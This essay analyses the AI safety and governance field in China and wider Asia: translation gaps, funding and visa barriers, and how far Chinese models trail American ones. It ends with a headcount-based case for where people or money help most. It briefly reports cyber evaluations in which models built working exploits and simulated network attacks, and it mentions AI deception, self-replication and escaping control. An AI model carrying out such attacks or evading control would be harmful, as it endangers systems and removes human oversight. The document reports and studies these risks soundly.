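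Four documents are too few to show that CSET has become slower in general. It had already translated a May 2024 draft of the national standard, so the final text was probably less urgent. But the technical document that CSET translated in five weeks contains advice on deception and self-replication that TC260 later dropped. The final standard had been in force for almost seven months before CSET's translation was ready, so someone who read only English and relied on the 2024 translation could easily have thought Chinese developers were getting more official advice on frontier AI risk than they were.

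The Chinese government also translates some documents itself. TC260 released version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework in Chinese and English together, according to SESEC. The English in official translations can differ from the Chinese, according to a reading list on China and AI that The Nonlinear Library podcast released as audio. Officials also translate what they want foreigners to read, so a foreigner who reads only official translations is likely to learn more about China's stated principles than about its filing rules.

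### What machine translation has changed

By 2026, anyone with a chatbot can get a readable English version of a Chinese regulation in minutes. Even before the current models, machine translation was better than many people assumed. *Open Phil is seeking bilingual people to help translate web content*, a 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, invited translators to apply for grants. In a comment on the post, a member of a group translating into Russian reported that Google Translate had made fewer mistakes than 80% of the human translators who sent in a test.

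That is one group's experience with one language. Nobody seems to have published a similar comparison for Chinese AI policy documents using 2026 models, so the improvement is noticeable but hard to measure.

The Russian group also found that most people overlook serious errors if a translation reads well. This matters more now that machine translations are rarely clumsy. If a program translates *anquan* as "safety" throughout, the text reads smoothly, and readers can't tell that the word can also mean "security". CSET still used a translation company and an editor for the chatbot standard in 2026, probably because its readers need to quote the rules accurately.

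The meaning of a Chinese policy document can depend on context that a translation doesn't supply. Any good translation program can correctly translate the State Council's 2025 promise of "legislative work" on AI, but readers will see it as a retreat only if they remember that earlier plans mentioned a draft law and know that Chinese officials choose such words carefully.

Machine translation has removed most of the difficulty of reading Chinese documents, but much less of the difficulty of finding them or judging how much they matter. For example, many of the Chinese groups missing from McAleese's headcount were already listed in an English report, so better translation would not have helped him find them.

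### Japanese, Korean and Southeast Asian languages

Japanese and Korean titles are easier to sort into safety and security than Chinese ones. Koreans usually distinguish *anjeon*, safety, from *boan*, security. The Japanese government often writes both English words phonetically, and calls its AI Safety Institute the *AI sēfuti insutityūto*. But in Thai, *khwam plotphai* can mean either safety or security, so a Thai policy may need the same careful reading as a Chinese one.

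ChinAI, DigiChina and AI Safety in China don't cover the rest of Asia. The most useful figures on the Japanese and Korean institutes are in the local languages, so someone who searched only in English could easily miss them. Machine translation helps a great deal with these sources. Language is less of a barrier in India, Singapore and the Philippines, where officials publish many policy documents in English.

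A lack of material in local languages can also keep people from entering the field. A Vietnamese student who reads English slowly may never finish an introductory course on AI risk, and so never apply for a job. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, paid for translations partly for this reason. The material it wanted translated included introductory courses on AI safety and AI governance.

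By November 2023, Open Philanthropy had made about 40 grants totalling $950,000 to part-time translators, or about $24,000 each, according to *Open Phil is seeking bilingual people to help translate web content*. It then ended that programme because its staff had too little time to run it, and asked for larger, full-time projects instead. In a later notice, Open Philanthropy reported spending a total of about $1.5 million on translation and listed recipients working in Japanese, Korean and Hindi. A newer version of that notice, *Funding for effective altruism related translation projects*, adds a Vietnamese group.

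In March 2023 the funder was particularly keen to fund work in Japanese, Korean and Vietnamese, because it had received few applications for them. People to do the work were harder to find than money. According to the post, readers who don't speak English may also struggle to act on what they read, since most jobs and events in the movement are in English-speaking places. A translated course will do little for a student in Hanoi unless someone there can supervise or employ them afterwards.

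### Citizenship, clearances and student vetting

Most jobs in China require strong Chinese. 80,000 Hours estimates that English speakers need about four times as long to learn it as most European languages. Full-time study for six to 18 months can be enough for conversation, but reading and writing formal Chinese takes several years. A course and living costs in Beijing come to about $1,500 to $1,700 a month, based on prices in the 80,000 Hours guide that are probably out of date. At those prices, learning to hold a conversation would cost between $9,000 and $31,000, plus lost earnings.

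According to 80,000 Hours, citizenship is seldom a formal requirement, but it matters most for work close to the Chinese government. That includes most governance research, because the universities and think tanks that do it are usually state-backed. Chinese citizens who study abroad for more than six months may become ineligible for some public-sector jobs, including police posts.

China's K visa, available since October 2025, lets young foreigners in science and technology apply without an invitation from a Chinese employer. It could help a foreign safety researcher join a laboratory in Shanghai, but it does much less for a foreign specialist in AI policy, who would still find it hard to get a post advising a ministry.

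In the United States, security clearance requirements can keep the people who know China best out of some government jobs. Only American citizens can get a clearance, and 80,000 Hours reports that significant ties to China can rule out even some of them. Helen Toner of CSET has suggested that a long stay in China, or close contact with Chinese nationals, could make getting a clearance harder. The official guidelines treat foreign contacts as a risk to weigh, not as an automatic bar. The Boren Awards, a federal programme, fund study abroad for Americans who want government jobs and list China among the preferred countries. Americans who study in China to prepare for government work may therefore have to explain that time to investigators.

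Few think-tank jobs need a clearance, so this mostly affects people who want to work in government. It is still a serious barrier to work on coordination between China and the West, because the officials who negotiate with Beijing need both a clearance and a good knowledge of China.

Britain vets some foreign students before they can begin postgraduate study in AI and other subjects with possible military uses. According to 80,000 Hours, the rules have applied to AI since September 2020 and cover Chinese students. The scheme exempts citizens of Japan, South Korea and Singapore, but not India. Chinese and Indian students who want to study AI safety in Britain therefore have an extra reason to choose another country or subject.

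China has also sanctioned foreign researchers. In March 2021, after the European Union imposed sanctions on Chinese officials, China sanctioned several European politicians, scholars and institutions, including the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Berlin, which 80,000 Hours calls Europe's leading think tank on China. Those named can't travel to China or do business there. In April 2025 China lifted its sanctions on members of the European Parliament, but not those on the institute. Its staff can still read Chinese documents and publish about them, but they can't visit Beijing to ask officials what the documents mean.

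Chinese institutions on the American Entity List that are relevant to AI safety include the Beijing laboratory BAAI, Z.ai, Huawei and SenseTime. The list's export limits generally don't cover published research, so an American and a Beijing scientist can still write an open paper together. But the American's employer may prefer to avoid the legal risk, and 80,000 Hours warns that a job at one of these institutions could make it harder to get an American security clearance later.

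### Money, documents and meetings

China's 2016 law on foreign non-profits is the largest barrier to funding work there from abroad. A foreign non-profit without a registered office can work there only through a Chinese partner, for up to a year at a time. People and organisations in mainland China may not accept its money outside these arrangements. It also can't fund political activities or raise money in China. The law treats groups from outside the mainland as foreign, including foundations in Hong Kong.

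A foreign donor could legally support a safety conference at Tsinghua University if the university agreed to be the partner and the authorities accepted the registration. An independent group that wanted to criticise a ministry's AI policy would struggle to find such a partner. Separate rules cover exchanges between foreign and Chinese universities or scientific institutes. Technical research can therefore get foreign support more easily than independent governance work.

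Practical obstacles can stop funding before legal ones arise. In Lao Mein (2023), *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community*, an anonymous writer in China described the founder of a technical alignment group who was paying for everything himself because he didn't know how to apply to Western non-profits. Lao Mein guessed that Chinese members of the effective altruism movement hadn't helped because each side assumed the other would have been in touch if money were needed. An introduction might have solved that, though a foreign grant would still have had to comply with the law.

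Documents can also be hard to get. China issued its final standard on training data in April 2025, but CSET had found no public copy of the full text by the time it published its translation of the draft. Companies that have to follow the standard can presumably get it, so this hinders outside scrutiny rather than the work itself. In spring 2023, CNKI, China's largest academic database, suspended many foreign universities' access to some of its collections, including theses and conference papers. Technical researchers lost little, because many Chinese papers on AI safety are freely available in English. But theses would help outsiders find out which students and supervisors work on the subject, information that is missing from headcounts.

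Short visits to China have become easier for many foreigners. Citizens of most European Union countries, Japan and South Korea can stay for up to 30 days without a visa, long enough for a conference, under a policy due to run until the end of 2026. Most Americans still need a visa. Closer American background checks make it less certain that Chinese researchers will get visas to the United States. Organisers can avoid some of these problems by meeting in a third country. The *Singapore Consensus* came out of such a meeting.

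A visa gets a visitor into the conference hall, but meeting officials may still take an introduction from one of a few well-connected professors.

### The caution about translating effective altruism

The effective altruism movement also limited its own work in Chinese. This may have affected work on AI risk, because the movement provided much of the field's early funding and many of its first recruits. Todd (2018), in *Why not to rush to translate effective altruism into other languages*, argued that most translation projects should wait and that Chinese should be among the last languages attempted.

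His main worry was that a bad first impression would be hard to correct. Many people still thought 80,000 Hours mainly advised readers to earn money and give it away, although it had said many times that this wasn't usually the best option. In China, a mistake could also lead to censorship or a ban. He thought the existing English books focused too much on charity, and that translating them into Chinese would spread ideas the movement had already revised.

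Translating key terms also caused problems. The first Chinese translation of "effective altruism", 有效利他主义, sounded foreign, implied a lot of self-sacrifice, and could be mistaken for a political ideology. One translation of "existential risk", 生存危机, differed by only one character from the Chinese name of a computer game, 生化危机. Todd suggested that a Chinese author might do better to start with the philosopher Mozi, who argued in about 400 BC for concern for everyone, than with Peter Singer.

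He wanted the movement to begin by talking to a small number of people with relevant expertise. Once there was a community of about 100, its members could write their own material and test it on each other before publishing. Another forum contributor, commenting on *More tech people are seeing China as a threat*, advised great caution in any public discussion of China because they feared that one perceived insult could get the movement banned and harm its members there.

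Several people replied to Todd that his case was mainly against publicity, not translation, because a small discussion group needs something to read and a translated text doesn't have to be advertised. A Chinese reader living in the West agreed with most of the post but thought professional translators could prepare a few core texts. This reader also doubted that personal contact was safer, having heard from missionary friends that police monitored their meetings. But a member of the German-speaking movement said that its early translations had left a false impression that was hard to correct. Todd later wrote that he had become more favourable to expansion, and praised a fellowship in China as a good example.

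The caution affected what people translated. Chinese was not among the 13 languages on Open Philanthropy's 2022 wish list, although the list wasn't meant to be complete, and the post advised care with some languages for political reasons. Open Philanthropy also named no Chinese project among its recipients. One commenter on *Question about contacting EAs in China* claimed that Todd's advice had delayed most translation into Chinese for many years, but *Working on global priorities and outreach in China* shows that at least two important books came out in Chinese anyway.

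The language barrier probably slowed effective altruism in China more than it slowed research on AI risk. Concordia AI had found 13 Chinese groups doing technical research on frontier safety by October 2023. Six months earlier, Lao Mein had written that only one group was doing technical alignment work. His definition may have been narrower, but he had also been looking at forums connected with effective altruism, where he found mostly expatriates and people outside China. Researchers at Chinese universities could read English papers and had their own reasons to study how models fail, so few of them needed a Chinese introduction to effective altruism.

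Lao Mein thought that linking AI safety to effective altruism did harm, because Chinese people were generally willing to listen to concerns about AI safety but found effective altruism strange. One person who replied described a more receptive public. Their interview about AI safety with a Chinese magazine got more than 100,000 views on WeChat and only positive comments. Both accounts suggest that a Chinese audience would listen to an argument about AI risk without first accepting effective altruism. If so, translating a good technical or policy text about AI would have been safer and more useful than translating the movement's general ideas, and the caution about translation needn't have applied to both.

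### Which barriers can anyone lower?

Money can lower some barriers quickly. CSET could translate final standards sooner if it had more funding for translators, and a grant of $24,000, the average in Open Philanthropy's programme, would cover much of the cost of translating an introductory course into Vietnamese. A donor could also pay for a few years of language study. But there is a shortage of applications for Japanese, Korean and Vietnamese, so a funder may have to look for translators instead of waiting for them to apply.

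This work needs people who can recognise which meaning of *anquan* applies, notice when a phrase disappears from a government plan, and know which laboratory to call about it. Lao Mein thought the lack of people who could work with both Western funders and Chinese engineers was the main reason the field hadn't grown. Machine translation reduces the time such people spend on routine reading, but it doesn't replace them. A funder can pay for their training, but they will need years of experience before both sides trust them.

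Only governments can change the rules on foreign non-profits, security clearances, student vetting, sanctions and exports. Outsiders can sometimes work within these rules, for instance by funding a university exchange or meeting in Singapore, but they can't make it legal for an independent policy group in Beijing to rely on foreign grants. A foreign donor can therefore do more to make existing Chinese work better known than to expand it. Japan and South Korea have no comparable restrictions on foreign grants, so a donor could fund new posts there as well as translations.

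## Should the small size of the field make it a priority?

The argument for prioritizing this work has three premises: what happens in China and the rest of Asia matters to frontier AI risk, few people there work on AI governance, and additional people could make a difference. All three have to be true of the same piece of work. Together they also have to make a stronger case for it than for the alternatives, because a donor who funds a researcher in Beijing can't spend that money in Washington.

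### How close are Chinese models to the leading ones?

The best Chinese models have trailed the leading American ones by seven months on average since 2023, according to the research organisation Epoch AI, which combines many test results into one index of general ability. The gap ranged from four to 14 months, and every model to lead the index in that period was American.

In May 2026, Epoch AI published a shorter estimate, which compared open-weight models with closed ones, which developers keep on their own servers. It found that open-weight models had lagged by an average of four months since January. This differs slightly from China's lag because, although the best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, some strong Chinese models are closed. The estimate is also imprecise. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on the index and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4, but the range of uncertainty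 around each score was wider than the gap between them.

Public tests may also understate how far behind open models are. According to the forum post *How far behind are open models*, they understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private tests, although poor hosting by outside companies may lower open models' scores on the private ones. Doubling the four-month gap gives eight months, which matches, perhaps by coincidence, what CAISI, as the American AI safety institute was then known, found for DeepSeek V4 in May using nine benchmarks, two of them private.

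Two government tests in July found shorter lags for Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which came out in June. CAISI (2026) judged it about as capable overall as an American model from December 2025, and about as good at cyberattacks as one from February. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that GLM-5.2 lagged by four to seven months on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

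Some reports on Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, made it sound as if the gap had vanished. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) said that K3 had "all but erased" the American lead, and cited a ranking for coding the visible part of websites. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) described a test in which seven models built an online shop for an imaginary coffee company. Most of the sites worked fully. K3 cost $11.91 to use, compared with $48.99 for Anthropic's Fable 5.

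K3 did much worse at attacking computers, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. The institutes also gave it 41 known flaws in software that powers the Chrome browser. K3 never ran its own code on the target, while the best American models did so in an average of 20 cases.

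The gap may now be widening again. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on cyber in October. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the gap could reach nine months. It attributed this to tighter American rules on renting out chips abroad and stronger defences against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's answers.

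| Source | Date | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Since 2023 | Best Chinese and American models, general ability | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 and leading American models, general ability | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Best open-weight and closed models, general ability | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models, general ability | About 6 months |
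| AISI | July 2026 | Two Chinese open-weight models and closed models, cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 and closed models, cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Tom's Hardware | November 2026 | Chinese and Western models, a forecast | Up to 9 months |

A model half a year behind can still do serious damage. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the updates, at about $1,000 each. K3 completed the whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't prevent the attempts. Running the same exercise with DeepSeek V4-Pro cost AISI an estimated $1.19, compared with about $85 for similar American models. Once people download a model, its developer also can't monitor how they use it.

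The decisions of a few Chinese companies matter a great deal for the risk of misuse. They probably matter less for loss of control, because the first model able to escape human control is more likely to come from the leading company. Chinese progress also depends partly on American progress, because Chinese laboratories learn from American models through distillation and copy methods that American laboratories have already shown to work. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind but would be 13 to 14 months behind if its laboratories couldn't follow American ones closely. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts American AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's.

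China also affects what American companies and officials are willing to do. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their lead over China allows. The first premise is therefore sound for China, but its importance depends on the danger in question.

### What can other Asian countries influence?

Japan, South Korea, Singapore and India have no developer as close to the frontier as China's. They have some influence over companies closer to the frontier because they supply parts, host data centers, buy AI services and bring governments together.

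Chips are South Korea and Japan's largest source of influence over AI. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, which leading AI chips need. Japanese companies supply machines and chemicals for chipmaking, and Japan has restricted exports of some of these machines since 2023. This influence may not last. Graylin and colleagues expect the Chinese memory maker CXMT to use money from its stock-market listing to expand its production of memory, including high-bandwidth memory.

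The location of data centres matters too. According to Graylin, Chinese companies still train their most advanced models largely on Nvidia chips accessed through partners abroad. Moonshot has allegedly used such chips in Southeast Asia. After the United States tightened its rules on this trade, Z.ai reportedly delayed its releases, and data centres in the region had spare capacity. A government in Southeast Asia could in theory ask for safety tests before a company rents enough computing power to train a frontier model. So far the United States has written the rules that matter, and it wrote them to slow China down rather than to make Chinese models safer.

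Customers elsewhere in Asia have some influence because Chinese developers earn little from text models at home and depend increasingly on sales abroad. If Japan or India required a test for dangerous capabilities before public bodies could buy an AI service, developers would have a commercial reason to run the test. The requirement wouldn't cover people who download the weights and run the model themselves.

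Singapore's main strength is diplomacy, since researchers from China and the United States already meet there. India hosted the global AI summit in February 2026 and has a large say in what developing countries ask for. Trade ministries, procurement offices and chip companies control most of the other sources of influence. Someone who wants to use South Korea's influence over memory chips should probably work on export policy, since another evaluator at the country's AI safety institute would hardly affect how that influence is used.

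### How much does a small headcount count for?

McAleese's table of non-technical AI safety organisations lists 35 full-time equivalents in China and 454 elsewhere. If the value of an additional person is inversely proportional to the number already working, one more person in China adds about 13 times as much as one more elsewhere (454 ÷ 35), before accounting for importance and tractability.

To include importance, *I*, and tractability, *k*, multiply by how the Chinese problem compares on each with the problem the others work on:

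$$\frac{\text{value of one more person in China}}{\text{value of one more person elsewhere}} = \frac{454}{35} \times \frac{I_{\text{China}}}{I_{\text{elsewhere}}} \times \frac{k_{\text{China}}}{k_{\text{elsewhere}}}$$

The two places are equally good choices when the ratios for importance and tractability multiply to 35/454, or about 8%. If the problem in China were half as important and half as tractable, the product would be 25%, and China would still be about three times as good a choice.

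The result depends heavily on the 35, which leaves out people at universities, ministry institutes and companies. The table below adds them in steps.

| Staff in China | Staff elsewhere | Relative value of one more person in China | Importance × tractability needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35, as counted | 454 | 13 | 8% |
| 135, with 100 uncounted | 454 | 3.4 | 30% |
| 335, with 300 uncounted | 454 | 1.4 | 74% |
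| 535, with 500 uncounted | 454 | 0.85 | 118% |
| 335, with 300 uncounted | 908, if the count elsewhere also missed half | 2.7 | 37% |

If there are 300 uncounted staff, nearly all of the advantage disappears. If there are 500, it reverses, and the Chinese problem would have to be more important or more tractable than the other one to be worth choosing. The number of uncounted staff is probably below 300 for frontier AI risk, since the illustrative total for all of China, including technical researchers, was 145, but it is almost certainly above 300 for AI governance in the broad sense.

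Lower importance can cancel the advantage just as easily. If importance were proportional to computing power, China's would be 1/16 of America's, or about 6%. That is below the 8% needed to break even with the lowest headcount. Computing power is a crude measure of importance, because anyone can download China's best models and many of the 454 people elsewhere don't work on American developers. Still, a plausible change to either number is enough to eliminate a 13-fold advantage. The small headcount is a reason to look into the field, but a poor reason to fund it without knowing what an extra person would do.

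### Could more people change anything?

Fields sometimes stay small because people have tried and failed. There is some evidence of this in China, where advice on deception and self-replication disappeared from the chatbot standard, and the leading laboratories treat safety mainly as compliance. If the work is only a tenth as tractable there as elsewhere, the factor of 13 shrinks to 1.3.

Other causes of the small headcount don't suggest that the work is hopeless. People in Beijing want to do it but can't find paid posts, and many foreigners can't read the documents. The law on foreign non-profits is harder to classify, because it makes the problem less tractable for a donor in London but has no bearing on whether good research would influence a ministry.

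Tractability also varies with the proposal. Graylin thought the loss-of-control proposals were unlikely to succeed, but several people he met in Shanghai volunteered their support for an international standard for safety evaluation, modelled on the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency. He also describes a session on cooperation without shared laws or much trust, which used the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 as its model. In that agreement, the American and Soviet navies settled on signals and rules for avoiding collisions. Countries could similarly agree on names for types of AI incident, a common format for reporting them, and thresholds for deciding which are urgent, and a few specialists could draft most of this.

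Governments may do the work anyway. Triolo thinks China has largely settled whether frontier AI needs dedicated safety institutions, and that foreigners who kept asking where its AI safety institute was may have been asking the wrong question. He sees a division of labour in which the Shanghai AI Laboratory builds the technical tools for testing, including OpenCompass, a platform with hundreds of benchmarks, while groups in Beijing define which risks to test for. One of them, led by Zeng Yi, has produced a benchmark that extends to catastrophic and existential risks. Japan's AI safety institute already has more money than it can easily use to hire staff.

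If an outsider does work that a government would have done two years later, the outsider's contribution is getting it done two years sooner. That could still matter a great deal when Chinese models reach a new American capability in about six months. States are also unlikely to supply some things at all. Triolo says that China still has to build a trusted, independent capacity to evaluate frontier models.

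Another objection is that the formula assumes a newcomer is as productive as the people already there, and in China many wouldn't be. 80,000 Hours says the strongest candidates for influential posts at Chinese think tanks have studied at a top Chinese university, preferably in a technical subject, and that a further degree in public policy helps. A foreign graduate with two years of Mandarin might achieve a tenth as much for the first few years, which would cancel most of the advantage of a small field. But a Tsinghua computer science graduate wouldn't have this handicap. People who don't speak Chinese can also test Chinese open-weight models from abroad, as the British institute does.

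### Could the work do harm?

A mistake can do more harm in a small field, because outsiders may judge everyone in it by one group's behaviour. 80,000 Hours worries particularly about people who act alone where a single misjudgement would hurt everyone. If ten groups are considering the same unwise public campaign and each has an independent 5% chance of going ahead, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. With 30 groups it is 79%, so growth makes this problem worse unless the groups consult each other. 80,000 Hours calls blacklisting by the Chinese authorities a nearly irreversible setback for an organisation, and blacklisting could also frighten off officials who had been willing to meet other organisations.

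The danger is greatest for publicity and political campaigning. A researcher who publishes a test for biological misuse, or translates a standard, is unlikely to limit future opportunities. Consulting experienced people before approaching an official takes little effort and would prevent many of the mistakes a newcomer might make.

Cooperation could help a government abuse AI or help a rival catch up. Better methods for making a model follow instructions would help it censor content as well as refuse to help with a weapon. 80,000 Hours warns that someone who joins a Chinese AI company to make it safer may instead speed up its progress, and gives a similar warning about American companies.

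Graylin sets out sceptics' objections to the deals that Chinese contacts proposed to him. Taking companies off American trade blacklists would give them real capabilities in return for goodwill, and joint safety work could make China's rules on political content look respectable. He thinks the sceptics are right about Beijing's motives, but that a deal is worth making if it improves on the present situation and gives each side a new way to check on the other. A shared list of incident types easily meets that standard because it gives away almost nothing. Removing a chip buyer from a blacklist is much harder to justify on safety grounds, and sharing the details of a cyberattack test could directly help an attacker.

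### Would the money do more in the United States?

The leading developers are American, so a rule that binds them would affect the most dangerous models first. According to ChinaTalk, the United States could adopt such a rule without an agreement with China and keep its lead. Suppose access to American models gives Chinese laboratories six months of progress. If American companies held new models back for six months of extra testing, Chinese laboratories would have about six months' less material to learn from, so the American lead might hardly change.

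Limits on computing power would reduce the United States' lead, but perhaps by less than people expect. Each further step in capability takes several times as much computing power as the last, so a developer that gives up a large share of its chips loses less capability than the size of the cut suggests. If ChinaTalk is right, coordination with China is useful but not essential, and money for American policy may do more. The argument is weaker for open-weight models that Chinese companies have already released, because an American rule can't recall them.

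Fear of China is also one of the main obstacles to American rules on AI. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes asking people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it felt able to slow down. Nobody had a clear answer. Qian argues that many American beliefs about China's advantages confuse plans with achievements or treat a few striking examples as typical. Correcting such beliefs contributes to American policy and requires knowledge of China, so analysts who do this work don't entirely have to choose between the two countries.

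Some people in Asia reject the idea that their countries are where the work is missing. The Chinese laboratory staff who blamed American chip limits rejected it, as did, in effect, Kim Hyun, the South Korean lawmaker who thought calls to slow down were meant for companies at the frontier. Many governments are more worried about being left without AI. In the more than 1,500 submissions received before the first United Nations dialogue on AI governance in July 2026, most non-government groups ranked safety first, while governments gave priority to building skills and access.

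These positions are partly self-interested, but Graylin reaches a similar conclusion from the American side. He thinks the United States lacks officials who could negotiate a technical arrangement with China and a political coalition to sustain it, and he calls this the first gap to address. His Chinese contacts often remarked that AI diplomacy has no equivalent of Henry Kissinger, someone with standing in both capitals. On this view, the scarcest people are in Washington, and a donor who looked only at headcounts in Asia would overlook that shortage.

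### What does 80,000 Hours recommend?

80,000 Hours has helped spread the claim that this work is neglected, but its current advice is cautious. It rates work on AI safety and governance related to China as "sometimes recommended", meaning that it will be the best option for some people if it suits them especially well. It bases that rating on only a "shallow investigation". Its older guide to China careers has the stronger rating "recommended", but much of the text dates from 2018.

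The career review expects the median person on this path to have little impact. To achieve a lot, a person would need four things:

- a position from which to influence important decisions at the time when someone has to make them
- enough judgement and expertise to push those decisions in the right direction
- AI that turns out to have very large benefits or dangers
- coordination problems that people can solve, but that wouldn't have solved themselves

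80,000 Hours thinks it somewhat unlikely that all four conditions will hold, but gives no probabilities. If each had an even chance and they were independent, all four would hold for about one person in 16. That person might achieve a great deal, but a typical person would achieve little. 80,000 Hours still recommends the path to some people because it thinks the rare successes are large enough to make the average impact high, and because knowledge of China is useful in other careers.

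That reasoning works better for a donor who can fund 20 people than for a graduate with one career, who will probably be among the 15 in 16. The backup options matter more to the graduate. They are good for someone with fluent Mandarin and a policy degree, but much weaker for someone who has spent five years in a narrow role at a Chinese company under American trade restrictions.

80,000 Hours also had a limited number of people in mind. It wanted ten or so China specialists within a few years and thought that producing them might take at least 30 people seriously trying the path, though it expected to need many more in the long run. So even the organisation most closely associated with the argument never concluded from the field's small size that anyone willing should join it.

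### Where would one more person or dollar help most?

The answer differs for people and money, and for people it depends on who they are.

| Use | What is scarce | Who or what helps most | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research inside China | Paid posts, and legal ways to fund them from abroad | Chinese researchers with technical training | Speeding up a developer, or producing results nobody acts on |
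| China expertise in the West | Posts for analysts who read Chinese and understand AI | Money for posts; bilingual analysts | Pressure to look for national advantage |
| Track-two dialogue | Trusted participants and detailed drafts | Technical staff who work between meetings | Agreements that bind nobody |
| Institutions elsewhere in Asia | Evaluators, and funding in some countries | Experienced testers and training | Work that never reaches frontier AI risk |

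Researchers inside China have the most direct route to the companies that build Chinese models. A safety researcher at Peking University or the Shanghai AI Laboratory can train students, work with developers and eventually help to draft standards. 80,000 Hours advises people to join a company only if its leaders already care about the risks, because a junior employee can rarely change their minds. One more Chinese researcher with the right supervisor may be the most valuable addition on the list. More foreign funding would help much less there, because the law limits what it can pay for.

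Foreign donors would probably do the most good by funding China expertise in the West. This is legal and fairly easy to fund, and it can improve American policy as well as policy towards China. Experts from three of the think tanks that 80,000 Hours recommends have testified before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. 80,000 Hours doubts that research groups with a longer-term focus have room for many full-time China staff, so donations could create new posts. The work could also backfire. An analyst at a national-security think tank may face pressure to show how the United States can stay ahead, and so add to the fear that Qian describes.

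Track-two dialogue costs less than a research institute, and Washington and Beijing need ideas for their official talks that both can accept. Another meeting of the same eminent scientists would probably add little, but specialists could add much more by working between meetings to agree on what counts as a serious incident, or by running the same test in two laboratories and comparing the results. This work requires contacts on both sides, so it doesn't suit newcomers. Its success also depends on governments, which may ignore the results.

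The headcount formula favours the rest of Asia even more than China, but it doesn't account for whether new work would duplicate Britain's. Britain's institute has 15 times as many testing specialists as South Korea's, so by the formula one more person in South Korea counts for 15 times as much as one more in Britain. Both institutes can download the same Chinese models, though, and a seventh South Korean evaluator who repeated Britain's published cyber tests would add little. New evaluators would add more by doing work that Britain can't easily do, such as checking whether safeguards work in Korean or Japanese, or preparing to test the models that South Korea is building with public money. An experienced evaluator who spent a year training others in Seoul or Tokyo could help with both, and wouldn't need Beijing's permission.
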